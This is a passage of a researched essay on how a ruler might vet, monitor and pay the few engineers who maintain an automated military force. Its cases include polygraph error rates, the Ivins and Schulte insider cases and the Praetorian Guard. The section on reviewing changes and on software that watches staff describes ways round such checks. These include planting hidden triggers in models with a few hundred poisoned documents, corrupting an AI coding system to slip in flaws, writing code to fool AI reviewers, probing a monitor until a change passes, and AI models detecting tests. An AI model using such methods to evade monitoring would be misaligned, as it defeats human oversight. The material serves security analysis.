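The stricter setting fails 16 per cent of loyal people, so it would fail about 48 in a staff of 300. If one maintainer in a thousand is disloyal, as in the committee's example, there is a 74 per cent chance that the staff contains no traitor and all the ruler's suspects are loyal.

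A small staff makes suspects easier to follow up because there are fewer of them. Schneier put the price of a clearance at $4,000. At that price, new background checks on all 48 suspects would cost $192,000, compared with $6.4 million for the 1,606 people who failed in the committee's example. If each suspect took one detective a month, four detectives could finish in a year.

But testing fewer people does not make the test more accurate. A maintainer who fails has about one chance in 200 of being a traitor, just as he would among 10,000, because the number of traitors and the number of false alarms shrink together. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test if a better one can check the positive results, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. The detectives would have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as an unexplained bank account, and a loyal engineer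 can't prove that he will never leak a key. Many of the 48 would probably go back to work under suspicion.

A ruler might prefer to dismiss everyone who failed and fill the posts with people who passed. With the stricter setting, this would cut the chance of having a traitor on the staff from 26 per cent to about 7 per cent. He would need about 57 qualified candidates for the 48 posts, since some of them would fail too. He would also give the 48 loyal engineers he dismissed good reason to hate him, and one of them might have left sabotage in his systems, as Davis Lu did with code that locked users out of his employer's network when his account was disabled. With the lenient setting, the ruler would lose only about one loyal engineer, but the chance of a traitor would still be 21 per cent.

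Repeating the test produces more false alarms. If the errors were random each year, more than 80 per cent of loyal maintainers would fail at least once in ten years. The errors probably wouldn't be random, because a person who is nervous this year will be nervous next year, so the same loyal people would fail repeatedly.

A second, different test could help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, and the ruler suspected only people who failed both, the number of innocent suspects would fall from 48 to about eight, but the chance of catching a traitor would also fall, from 80 to 64 per cent. The committee thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

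All these figures make the polygraph look better than it is, because the committee deliberately assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. The 57 studies it relied on covered specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the examiner knew what to ask about. In screening, the examiner has to ask general questions, which two people who have done the same minor thing may understand differently. A trained spy may also have learned to control the reactions that the machine measures. Even an accurate test can't detect a grievance that someone develops after taking it.

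The National Research Council committee thought that polygraphs might still deter spies and prompt confessions, as long as people believed in them. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a fake machine they think is real. Engineers are perhaps the employees least likely to keep believing in polygraphs. The committee also warned that screening could drive away people with scarce skills. Losing them would hurt a staff of 300 more than an army.

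The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a 16 per cent error rate, that would reduce false alarms from about 3,200 to at most 400. There would still be about 200 false alarms for every spy caught, unless spies were more common in the remaining posts.

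### Watching people who have already passed

Because people change after they pass a check, the American armed forces keep watching those who work with nuclear weapons. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) describes the procedure. A certifying official reviews a candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews him. Everyone selected takes drug tests, and people in certain nuclear command and control posts can also face random polygraphs. The official and others must then keep the person under "frequent and consistent" observation. Since nobody can prove that a person is reliable, officials presume he is until they have evidence that he is not. They can then remove him temporarily or permanently.

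Changes in behavior are easier to notice in a small staff. A supervisor with 15 engineers will notice when one of them starts drinking at lunch or stops talking to his colleagues, and sooner than a general with a brigade would.

The Energy Department ran a similar programme for employees who could do unacceptable damage to national security. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a profile covering 1992 to 2000, gives the reasons people left the programme. Generally less than 5 per cent of removals each year were for conduct that raised doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others were for administrative reasons, such as retirement, late paperwork or a change in the job.

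That percentage is a share of the people removed, so it does not show how many of the staff failed. If a staff of 300 lost 30 people a year, at most one or two would be removed for conduct, a category that covers the merely unreliable as well as the disloyal. So few removals could mean that the earlier screening had worked or that supervisors were failing to spot such people.

### Bruce Ivins and Joshua Schulte

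In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland, had done it alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from.

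If the FBI was right that Ivins was behind the anthrax attacks, the vetting failed badly. He held a security clearance despite a long history of mental illness, and in 2000 he had written to a colleague about his own paranoid thoughts. A panel led by a psychiatrist concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him and that the information had been available in his records. He passed a polygraph in 2002, although investigators later decided that he had used countermeasures. The FBI had also asked him to help analyse the anthrax, because few people understood the material.

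Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA, which investigates its employees and gives them polygraphs. After he feuded with a colleague in 2016, his managers moved him to another branch and took away some of his administrator rights. Within weeks, according to prosecutors, he used access he still had to copy the unit's tools and delete the logs of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

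In a review that Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020, the CIA blamed its own security practices as well as the thief. Users had shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The agency did not properly monitor what users did on the system, so it learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

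The engineers who needed watching also ran the computers that could have recorded everything they did. Such recording was supposed to make a small staff easy to supervise, but the reviewers found that the unit had put its job of building tools ahead of securing its own systems.

Bunn and Sagan warned of most of this in their 2014 guide. They advise managers not to rely on background checks, and not to assume that anyone will read warning signs properly or that staff follow the security rules. One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His extreme views had alarmed other doctors for years, but his superiors kept writing favourable reports about him. A small staff may be especially prone to ignoring warning signs. The supervisor who sees an engineer every day is in the best position to notice a change, but he is also likely to be the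 engineer's friend, and by reporting him he may lose the only person who understands the key system.

These famous failures can't show how often vetting fails, because people rarely write about vetted groups whose members stayed loyal. The failures do show that clearances and polygraphs can miss people whose colleagues already knew something was wrong.

### What the strictest private standard asks for

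AI companies are now designing controls for staff in their most sensitive roles. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would need to withstand the most capable state intelligence agencies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with help from security staff at the leading AI companies and hope that companies could meet it by 2028 or 2029.

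The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the files that make up the company's most powerful models. Every employee fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal record checks to close surveillance of what custodians do on restricted systems. People at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel plans, and accept restrictions after they leave.

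The holders of a drone fleet's signing keys would belong at the top level. Only custodians may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The system enforces a two-person rule for sensitive operations.

Checks thirteen months apart would have been too infrequent to catch Schulte, who went from a workplace dispute to a massive theft in much less time. The draft therefore strongly emphasizes monitoring between checks. It reproduces guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends using personnel records because some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues.

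That advice is reasonable for catching saboteurs, but it could count against engineers who are loyal to the constitution. An engineer who objects to removing a safeguard against firing on demonstrators will probably also be disgruntled and in conflict with his colleagues, so his personnel file could look much like Davis Lu's before the sabotage. A ruler who removed everyone with such a file would reduce the risk of sabotage but also lose the people most likely to refuse him.

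In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough. A company can check only what it may lawfully see, so they suggest that it may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. Government help would be most useful for finding a spy whose foreign contacts appear in an intelligence file. It would be less useful for finding an employee with a grievance, since Ivins and Schulte both had government clearances. They say that dual authorisation is particularly important because private vetting is limited.

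Other specialists seem to share this ranking. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would do most to protect AI systems. Vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities is among the priorities but not among the ten they rated most important, several of which are technical controls on what people and programs can do. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing, so they had an interest in some of the recommendations.

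*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement in February 2026 that it had not achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. The paper adds that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. A ruler who buys his drones' models from such a company is exposed to this risk however carefully he vets his own staff.

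Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, provided that the vetting is thorough and people have strong reasons to fear being caught. For a staff of 300, this is weak evidence, because the lenient polygraph setting would flag about one person whether or not there was a traitor, and that person would usually be innocent.

### Who can judge a change

If a tank battalion leaves its barracks at two in the morning without orders, the sentry and anyone who lives on the road will see it. They can report it to the ministry without knowing anything about tanks. Plotters sometimes disguise such movements as exercises, but the general staff can quickly check whether it ordered one.

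Only people who understand a piece of software can tell whether a change to it is dangerous. Suppose a military's drones reject any order more than five minutes old, so that an enemy can't record an order and send it again later. A maintainer proposes raising the limit to 24 hours because the drones keep losing contact in the mountains. The reason may be true, but the change would also let somebody who had recorded yesterday's orders send the drones back to yesterday's target. A retired general reviewing the change would see only a new number, and would need an engineer who knows the system to point out the danger.

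Even that engineer can't tell whether the maintainer made a mistake or planned an attack. He will probably suggest 30 minutes instead and think no more about it. The maintainer can try something else next month at no loss, whereas a colonel who turned his battalion back halfway to the palace would have to explain why it was marching there.

A small staff makes this worse, even though the ruler has fewer people to watch, because few colleagues can judge each person's work. An officer corps of 10,000 contains thousands of people who can tell whether another officer's conduct is normal. In the arrangement of 20 systems described earlier, perhaps four colleagues understand a signer's work well enough to judge it, and they are also his friends.

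A saboteur can also hide among ordinary errors. Around 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, because he knew the plant's accounts allowed for small losses. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers using the same trick in software, by corrupting an AI coding system so that it adds security flaws to American programs, but rarely enough to stay within the normal rate of mistakes. A human maintainer who wrote one bad line a year would be even harder to notice.

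Training data is even harder to review. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in both a small model and one more than 20 times larger. If a military trained a model on ten million documents, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250. Reading 10,000 would raise the chance to 22 per cent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the document as malicious.

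A programmer using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to xz, a small compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. He then hid code in it that could have given him access to huge numbers of computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the hidden code in 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. It nearly went undetected even though anyone could have read most of the tool's code, and a military's code has far fewer readers.

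### Software that watches the staff

AI systems can read code, so they might ease the shortage of qualified reviewers. An AI monitor could compare every change with the reason given for it and watch for unusual behaviour, such as a maintainer opening files his work does not require.

Monitoring changes looks unpromising at first because nearly all the alarms can be false. In an invented example, 300 maintainers each make two changes a day over 250 working days, or 150,000 changes a year, one of which is malicious. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones would raise about 1,500 false alarms a year. The chance that any particular alarm is real would be about one in 1,900, much lower than for a failed polygraph.

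But alarms about code changes are easier to deal with. There would be about six each working day, and another engineer could look into each one. He can examine the change itself and hold it back without accusing anybody. An engineer who has to explain a line of code will be less offended than one who has failed a lie detector test. A ruler would therefore do better to spend his effort on monitoring changes than on testing people. However, the engineer checking the alarms may stop looking carefully after a thousand false ones.

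A monitor would also add to the protection of a second signature. If the second signer and the monitor each missed one malicious change in five, and their misses were independent, only 4 per cent would get through. But a change subtle enough to get past an experienced engineer would probably be more likely to get past the monitor too.

Nobody has published good evidence of how well such monitors catch human insiders. Delaney and colleagues want AI companies to report what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch and how often those monitors raise false alarms. For human insiders, they want regulators to know whether companies log every use of their internal models and look for unusual patterns. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond what companies normally report. The best public figures are for monitoring AI agents, and they are discouraging because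 people at Anthropic read very few of the records the software flags.

A ruler can test an AI monitor more often than he can test people. Anthropic deliberately trains some models to misbehave, to check whether its monitoring detects them. A military could likewise test its monitor on thousands of malicious changes without making an engineer nervous or warning him that a test was coming. But AI models can sometimes detect a test, and the results would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

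A maintainer has the time and knowledge to find malicious changes that a monitor misses. If he can use the monitor himself, he can submit variations of a change until one passes, unless somebody notices his attempts. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code or data specifically to mislead an AI system that reviews it, and that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If the same AI model writes and reviews the updates, one person who planted a hidden loyalty in it would have corrupted both the writing and the review.

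If the system's maintainers also maintain the monitor, one of them can turn it off or set it to ignore him, much as Schulte deleted his logs. A separate organisation could maintain the monitor instead, without permission to change the system itself. The ruler would then have a second small staff to worry about, but a traitor in either one would need help from the other.

Who receives the alarms also matters. A monitor that reads the staff's messages will flag two engineers asking each other whether an order is legal as easily as two engineers planning sabotage. If only the president receives the alarms, he can remove the people who might have refused an order before he gives it. If a court or a legislature's inspectors receive them too, and the monitor covers requests from the president's office as well as the engineers' changes, it can expose an unlawful order that a perfectly obedient staff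 was about to carry out.

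## Pay, scarcity and the cost of replacing an engineer

A ruler who cannot identify the disloyal engineers on his staff can still try to ensure that disloyalty would leave them worse off. Rulers have long done this with officers, who know that many others want their commands. It is harder with engineers who understand one particular weapons system, because the ruler may have no one to replace them.

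### Two hundred posts

Selectorate theory offers a way to measure this difference. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. In an autocracy, these are usually people whose military rank or party membership lets them install or remove leaders. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

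The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader pays for support. Suppose a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them up to $100, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. By the same logic, a ruler who depended on only 200 maintainers would have more reason to spend money on them and less to spend it on courts or hospitals.

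The size of the selectorate affects how much supporters fear losing their places. A challenger will promise rewards to anyone who helps him, but once in power he can choose from the whole selectorate and may prefer other people. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's (W/S), called the loyalty norm. The lower it is, the more he risks by defecting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, adds that changing sides carries no risk or loss if W equals S.

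Suppose a ruler has 200 commands to fill and 10,000 eligible officers. An officer who helps a challenger has a 2 per cent chance of a command afterwards. If the ruler has 200 maintainers' posts and only 400 qualified engineers, an engineer who does the same has a 50 per cent chance of keeping his job.

The difference affects how much the ruler has to pay. Let a post be worth *g* dollars a year more to its holder than his next best job, and suppose he values each year's money at 90 per cent of the previous year's. A post he expects to keep for good is then worth 10*g* to him today. If he defects, the challenger pays him *c* at once, and from next year he has a W/S chance of a similar post. He stays loyal as long as

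c < g × (10 − 9 × W/S)

If the challenger can offer $500,000, the ruler has to make an officer's post worth about $51,000 a year more than the officer's next best job, and an engineer's post worth about $91,000 more. If every qualified person already had a post, the figure would be $500,000. These figures assume the plot is certain to succeed. A plot that might fail would narrow the gap, because someone who joins a failed plot gets no post from anyone.

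With 20 posts and 40 qualified engineers, the ratio of posts to candidates is also 0.5, so a ruler who replaces a large officer corps with a few engineers gains nothing on this measure unless he has many more engineers to choose from.

He could train another 600 engineers, which would bring the ratio down to 0.2 and the extra pay each maintainer needs down to about $61,000, saving $6 million a year across 200 posts. At $100,000 each, the training would cost $60 million, which would take about ten years to recover. Meanwhile, the 800 engineers without posts would need other jobs, perhaps abroad, and their knowledge of the system would go out of date.

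*A Dictator's Guide on Ruling for Life* (Zakharov, 2013) lists Bueno de Mesquita's five rules for staying in power. Two of them are to rely on as few associates as possible and to be able to replace any associate easily. Automating an army makes the first rule much easier to follow but the second harder.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method used to support selectorate theory suffers from omitted variable bias, so it may credit coalition size with the effects of something left out of the analysis. Those tests were about how countries choose their leaders, so they are weak evidence about a staff of 200 either way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also treat all members of the selectorate as interchangeable, which is a bigger problem here because engineers are not. Perhaps 400 people have the right training, but only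 five may know how the submarines' software works.

### Engineers whom every ruler needs

If any new ruler would need the same 200 engineers, they would keep their jobs whoever won a coup. They would not have to guess the winner, unlike the colonel in Singh's account of coups, who could be ruined by backing the loser. They would risk little by joining a plot, since even a ruler who discovered it might be unable to do without them, but they would have little to gain from it because they would be doing the same work for somebody else. After 1945, German rocket engineers who had built missiles for Hitler built them for the United States and the Soviet Union.

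Such engineers would probably not attack the ruler, but they would have little reason to save him either. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) makes this point about armies. A dictator needs soldiers who can defeat a rebellion, and older theories focused on the danger that they would overthrow him. Paine points out that they can also betray him by not fighting the rebels. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. In his model, competent soldiers stay loyal only when the rebels are so radical that they threaten everyone in the regime.

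If a crowd were approaching the palace and the drones had stopped responding, an engineer who expected the next ruler to keep him on might not stay up all night to fix them, and nobody could tell from the logs that he could have tried harder.

The engineers' safety can change over time. In the week of a coup, nobody else can run the system, so the people in the posts are the whole pool and W equals S. Three years later, the new ruler may have trained others or handed much of the work to AI systems. Engineers who help a challenger because he can't do without them therefore have reason to ask how long that will last. Even a ruler who relies on the staff as a whole can make an example of one person, because the drones will still fly if he imprisons one maintainer out of 200.

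Engineers' job security may help protect the constitution. An officer with a 2 per cent chance of another command has a strong reason to obey an unlawful order, while an engineer whom every government needs can refuse it at less risk. Many countries give judges secure posts for a similar reason. But a secure post only removes the fear of refusing. Judges have also sworn to uphold the law, whereas an engineer who cares mostly about his code may obey whoever is in power.

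### Why rulers hire less able people

A ruler could look for engineers who have more to lose if he falls. These tend to be the less able ones, and economists' models differ on why.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin imagine a dictator with an outside enemy and a vizier, or chief minister, who could betray him to that enemy. The vizier gains from betrayal only if the dictator is weak enough to lose, and a competent vizier is better at recognising that weakness. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

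Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ruler is weak one year in five, and that a vizier gains as much by betraying a weak ruler as he loses by betraying a strong one. The vizier should betray him only if weakness seems more likely than not. A vizier who cannot judge the ruler's strength always puts the chance of weakness at 20 per cent and stays loyal. A vizier who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time is right in 69 per cent of the years when he concludes that the ruler is weak, so he betrays him in those years. A vizier who judges correctly less than 80 per cent of the time stays loyal even when he suspects weakness, because his suspicions are wrong more often than right.

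Judging whether a government will fall takes political skill, which an engineer who is brilliant at cryptography may lack. But the engineers who maintain the systems know things that ministers don't, such as which headquarters have stopped sending orders and how many drones are out of action. A ruler could not keep this knowledge from them by hiring less able engineers, because it comes from access to the systems.

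*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) explains why dictators may prefer less competent subordinates by looking at their outside options, meaning what they could do after leaving the ruler's service. In his model, a subordinate does a job, such as running the economy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, his successor may hire people who are out of work. Zakharov finds that less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care about performance hire more competent people and have shorter reigns, while those who care more about the future hire incompetent people more often.

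Suppose an excellent engineer has an 80 per cent chance that the next ruler would hire him, and a mediocre one who owes his job to the president has a 10 per cent chance. If the president falls, the first expects to lose 20 per cent of the value of his post and the second 90 per cent. The mediocre engineer therefore has four and a half times as much reason to protect the president, even if both are paid the same. An able engineer the president has dismissed may have reason to want the president to fall.

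A person can also be disloyal by leaving at a bad moment. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models election campaigns in which only the winning team gets a reward and talented staff may quit when their team drops in the polls. A leader can keep them by paying more than they could earn elsewhere, but it may be cheaper to hire a less able person who will stay.

In one version of Dessein and Garicano's model, the team fails if any one member quits. They find that a political leader may give the most critical task to a low-skilled loyalist, because a departure there would do the most damage. An organisation would ordinarily give that task to its best person. For an automated force, the critical task might be holding the signing key. A ruler following this logic would give the key to someone loyal but less skilled, who would be less likely than an expert to notice that an update was dangerous.

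Rulers' preference for mediocre subordinates has limits. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model in which the subordinate may seize power. Rulers in that model generally recruit people who are neither too incompetent nor too competent. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, who served Stalin but was no rival to him. More competent rulers can recruit abler subordinates, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey with İsmet İnönü. If the rewards of power are large enough, the ruler may recruit nobody.

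Repression may make the problem worse. In a later working paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but leaves him with more to lose, so he comes to value loyalty more than competence. A president whose drones have killed demonstrators might face prison if he lost office, so he would want engineers who would never turn against him, even if they made more mistakes.

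A careless engineer can ground a fleet in an afternoon, whereas a minister who mismanages the economy may take years to ruin it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that replacing the staff with loyalists cuts the ten-year chance of sabotage from 10 per cent to 2. If the loyalists are also clumsier, and the chance of an accident that grounds the fleet rises from 5 per cent to 20, the overall chance of losing the fleet during those ten years rises from about 15 per cent to 22. The ruler might still prefer the loyalists, because a saboteur would ground the fleet on the day of a coup, and an accident is unlikely to happen that day.

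### The bomb programmes of Iraq and Libya

Rulers who wanted nuclear weapons depended on specialists whose work they could not judge. Seven states tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, taking seven years on average. Since 1970, only three of the ten that tried have succeeded, taking 17 years on average. The political scientist Jacques Hymans drew attention to this decline in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which McAllister, Chase and colleagues discuss in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013).

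Hymans blames bad management. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he said that most early programmes belonged to states whose bureaucracies encouraged scientists to work professionally, while most later ones belonged to authoritarian states whose politicised bureaucracies stifled them. He named Gaddafi's Libya and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as clear examples of the later group. His contrasting case is China. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of his book (2013), Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb, but a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, was free to draw on his staff's nationalism and professionalism, and they tested one after about five years.

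Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used archives and interviews to study the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya. Her summary of the research, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), reports that neither ruler closely monitored his programme. Both had weakened their state institutions to keep power in their own hands, so neither had people who could check what the scientists told him. Saddam realised that he was not getting the full story but had no way to verify what he heard.

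In Libya, some scientists stayed at home because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was so low. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that the regime could not simply fire them, partly because Libya had so few scientists. Egyptians on the staff went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, and apparently won better conditions. Gaddafi spent enormous sums on equipment, some of which stayed unopened because the technicians feared that the unsteady electricity supply would break it.

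The Iraqi regime used more force. Hussain al-Shahristani, a scientist who refused to work on a bomb, spent more than a decade in prison. The regime also detained Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had spoken up for him and who later led much of the weapons work. But fear did not make the scientists honest. Braut-Hegghammer writes that in 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil.

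Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the programme. Kamil was notoriously brutal to his employees and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never carried out the threat. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. The programme began to make progress, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In 1995 Kamil, a relative whom Saddam had trusted to control the scientists, betrayed him more openly than they did by defecting to Jordan and talking to United Nations weapons inspectors.

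The specialists disagree about how much political control explains. In the roundtable, Gaurav Kampani doubts that bad and meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wants Hymans to pay more attention to other explanations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year the success rate drops, and seventeen programmes are too few to separate the effects of causes that changed at the same time.

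For a ruler with an automated force, a lack of honest auditors may matter more than meddling. He would notice if his drones stopped flying sooner than Gaddafi noticed that his centrifuges did not work, but a hidden flaw in an update would be just as hard for him to detect. If he broke up the institutions that might threaten him, he could lose the only people able to find such a flaw.

### The tsar's officers in the Red Army

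In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed an army quickly but had few people who could command one. Trotsky, by then in charge of the war effort, recruited former tsarist officers. The Red Army took in roughly 48,000 of them during the civil war, and many had no sympathy for the revolution.

Trotsky paired commanders with political commissars, who had to sign an order before it took effect. This was a two-person rule in which the second person was chosen for loyalty instead of expertise. A commissar could see that a regiment was marching towards the enemy's lines to surrender, but he might not recognise a plan of attack designed to fail. In September 1918 Trotsky also told staff to record where officers' families lived and ordered the arrest of defectors' families. It is unclear how often anyone carried this out.

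Some officers defected anyway. Trotsky recalled in his autobiography that Lenin once suggested getting rid of the tsar's officers altogether. Trotsky replied that there were at least 30,000 of them, that a hundred were reliable for every traitor, and that the army could not replace them. He was defending his own policy, so he had reason to understate the treason. If he was right, about 1 per cent of the officers were disloyal. An army could tolerate that because each traitor could take only his own unit or knowledge to the enemy. The same rate would be much harder to tolerate among maintainers, any of whom might be able to disable the whole force.

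The Bolsheviks also trained their own commanders, who made up most of the command staff by the end of the civil war. The old officers then lost the protection that scarcity had given them, and in 1930 and 1931 the secret police arrested thousands of them. An indispensable engineer who served a new ruler might lose his protection in the same way.

### Scientists the state will not let go

Russia has prosecuted scientists it can hardly replace. In 2022 and 2023 it arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, three specialists in hypersonic flight at an institute in Novosibirsk, and accused them of treason. In 2024 courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk to 15. The trials were closed to the public, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

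In May 2023 colleagues published an open letter defending the three men. They wrote that the institute had checked the men's papers and conference talks for secret information and found none. They said they no longer knew how to do their jobs, because ordinary scientific work could now count as treason. They also warned that the best students were refusing to join them and that talented young staff were leaving science. As friends of the men, they had reason to stress the damage, but they were also best placed to see who was applying for jobs.

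Loyalty norms help explain why replacing an engineer is expensive. The threat of prison makes working for a foreign state much riskier, but a scientist can reduce that risk only if he knows what the state will punish. If even approved work can lead to a treason charge, loyal scientists are at risk as well as disloyal ones, and the safest choice is to avoid the field. The pool of qualified people then shrinks, and everyone left in it becomes harder to replace.

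China has tried to keep its AI specialists from leaving. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared the travellers might reveal secrets, or the American government might detain one as a bargaining chip. The next month, reports said the AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 officials reportedly barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving China while they reviewed the sale.

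Most of these people work on commercial AI, and the restrictions seem aimed more at protecting technology than at preventing a coup. But they would affect maintainers in the same way. An engineer who can't go abroad loses his best outside option, and every engineer kept at home adds to the ruler's pool of replacements. Over several years the pool might shrink instead, because talented students who want to travel could choose another subject or leave before they learn anything secret. Engineers who never meet foreign colleagues may also fall behind. Holding an engineer's passport doesn't prevent him from damaging the system he works on, and it gives him a new reason to want to.

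### What each method costs

Engineers are harder to keep with pay than officers are, because companies also want to hire engineers. If an AI company would pay a maintainer $400,000 a year and the state pays him $150,000, matching the offer for 300 maintainers would cost the state an extra $75 million a year. The hypothetical state in the earlier example spent $50 million a year on loyalty in total. Few companies would offer as much to a colonel whose skill is moving a brigade.

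A ruler could avoid having to outbid other employers for his engineers by building a system so unusual that knowledge of it was useless anywhere else. The engineers would then have worse job options, like the career politicians whom Dessein and Garicano consider less likely to quit. But the ruler would also depend on them more, because nobody outside the staff could replace them or check their work.

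Privileges such as a dacha, a rank or protection from prosecution cost less and tie their holder to the ruler who granted them, since the next ruler may take them away. An engineer might value a good laboratory, interesting problems and freedom from political meetings more than a title. Hymans thinks these conditions also helped the Chinese bomb programme, so a ruler who offers them may not have to trade competence for loyalty, though he does have to avoid interfering in the work.

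| Method | Hold on an officer | Hold on an engineer | Cost in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Strong, because few companies want his training | Weaker, because companies bid for his | Little, since good pay attracts able people |
| Privilege | Strong while a successor might take it away | Stronger when it includes freedom to do good work | High if posts go to favourites |
| Surveillance | Can catch him recruiting others | Needs skilled reviewers to judge his work | Reviewers' time, and applicants who dislike being watched |
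| Threats | Strong, because many others want his post | Strong against one person, weak against the whole staff | High, because frightened staff hide mistakes |
| Blocked exit | Modest, because few officers have offers abroad | Strong at first | Grows as students avoid the field |

The table is about loyalty to the ruler. Someone who wanted the engineers to be loyal to the constitution would fill it in differently, particularly the row on blocked exit. An engineer with a standing job offer from a company can resign the day a president asks him to remove a safeguard, while one whose passport the president holds may feel he has to comply. The president can ask somebody else after a resignation, but with only 400 people qualified for 200 posts, he would run out of candidates much sooner than he would run out of officers.

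## Whether indispensable technicians could become a praetorian class

A ruler who runs short of replacements for his engineers has to bargain with them. If he always gave in, they could become a praetorian class, a group that uses a ruler's dependence on it for protection to extract payment or to install and remove rulers. The name comes from the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors for about three centuries and murdered several of them.

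### How guards became makers of emperors

Augustus, the first emperor, seems to have understood the danger. He formed only nine cohorts of guards, about 5,000 men, and kept at most three in Rome and the rest in nearby towns. Under his successor Tiberius, the Guard's commander, Sejanus, moved them all into one camp on the edge of the city. The frontier legions were far larger but weeks away, so the Guard could now kill or protect anyone in the palace before the legions could intervene.

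In AD 41, officers of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Caligula, and the Senate declared that the Republic was back. But guardsmen looting the palace found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding behind a curtain, took him to their camp and proclaimed him emperor. This protected their jobs, because a republic would have had no use for an imperial guard. The senators had no force to match the Guard and gave way. Claudius paid each guardsman 3,750 denarii, about five years' wages.

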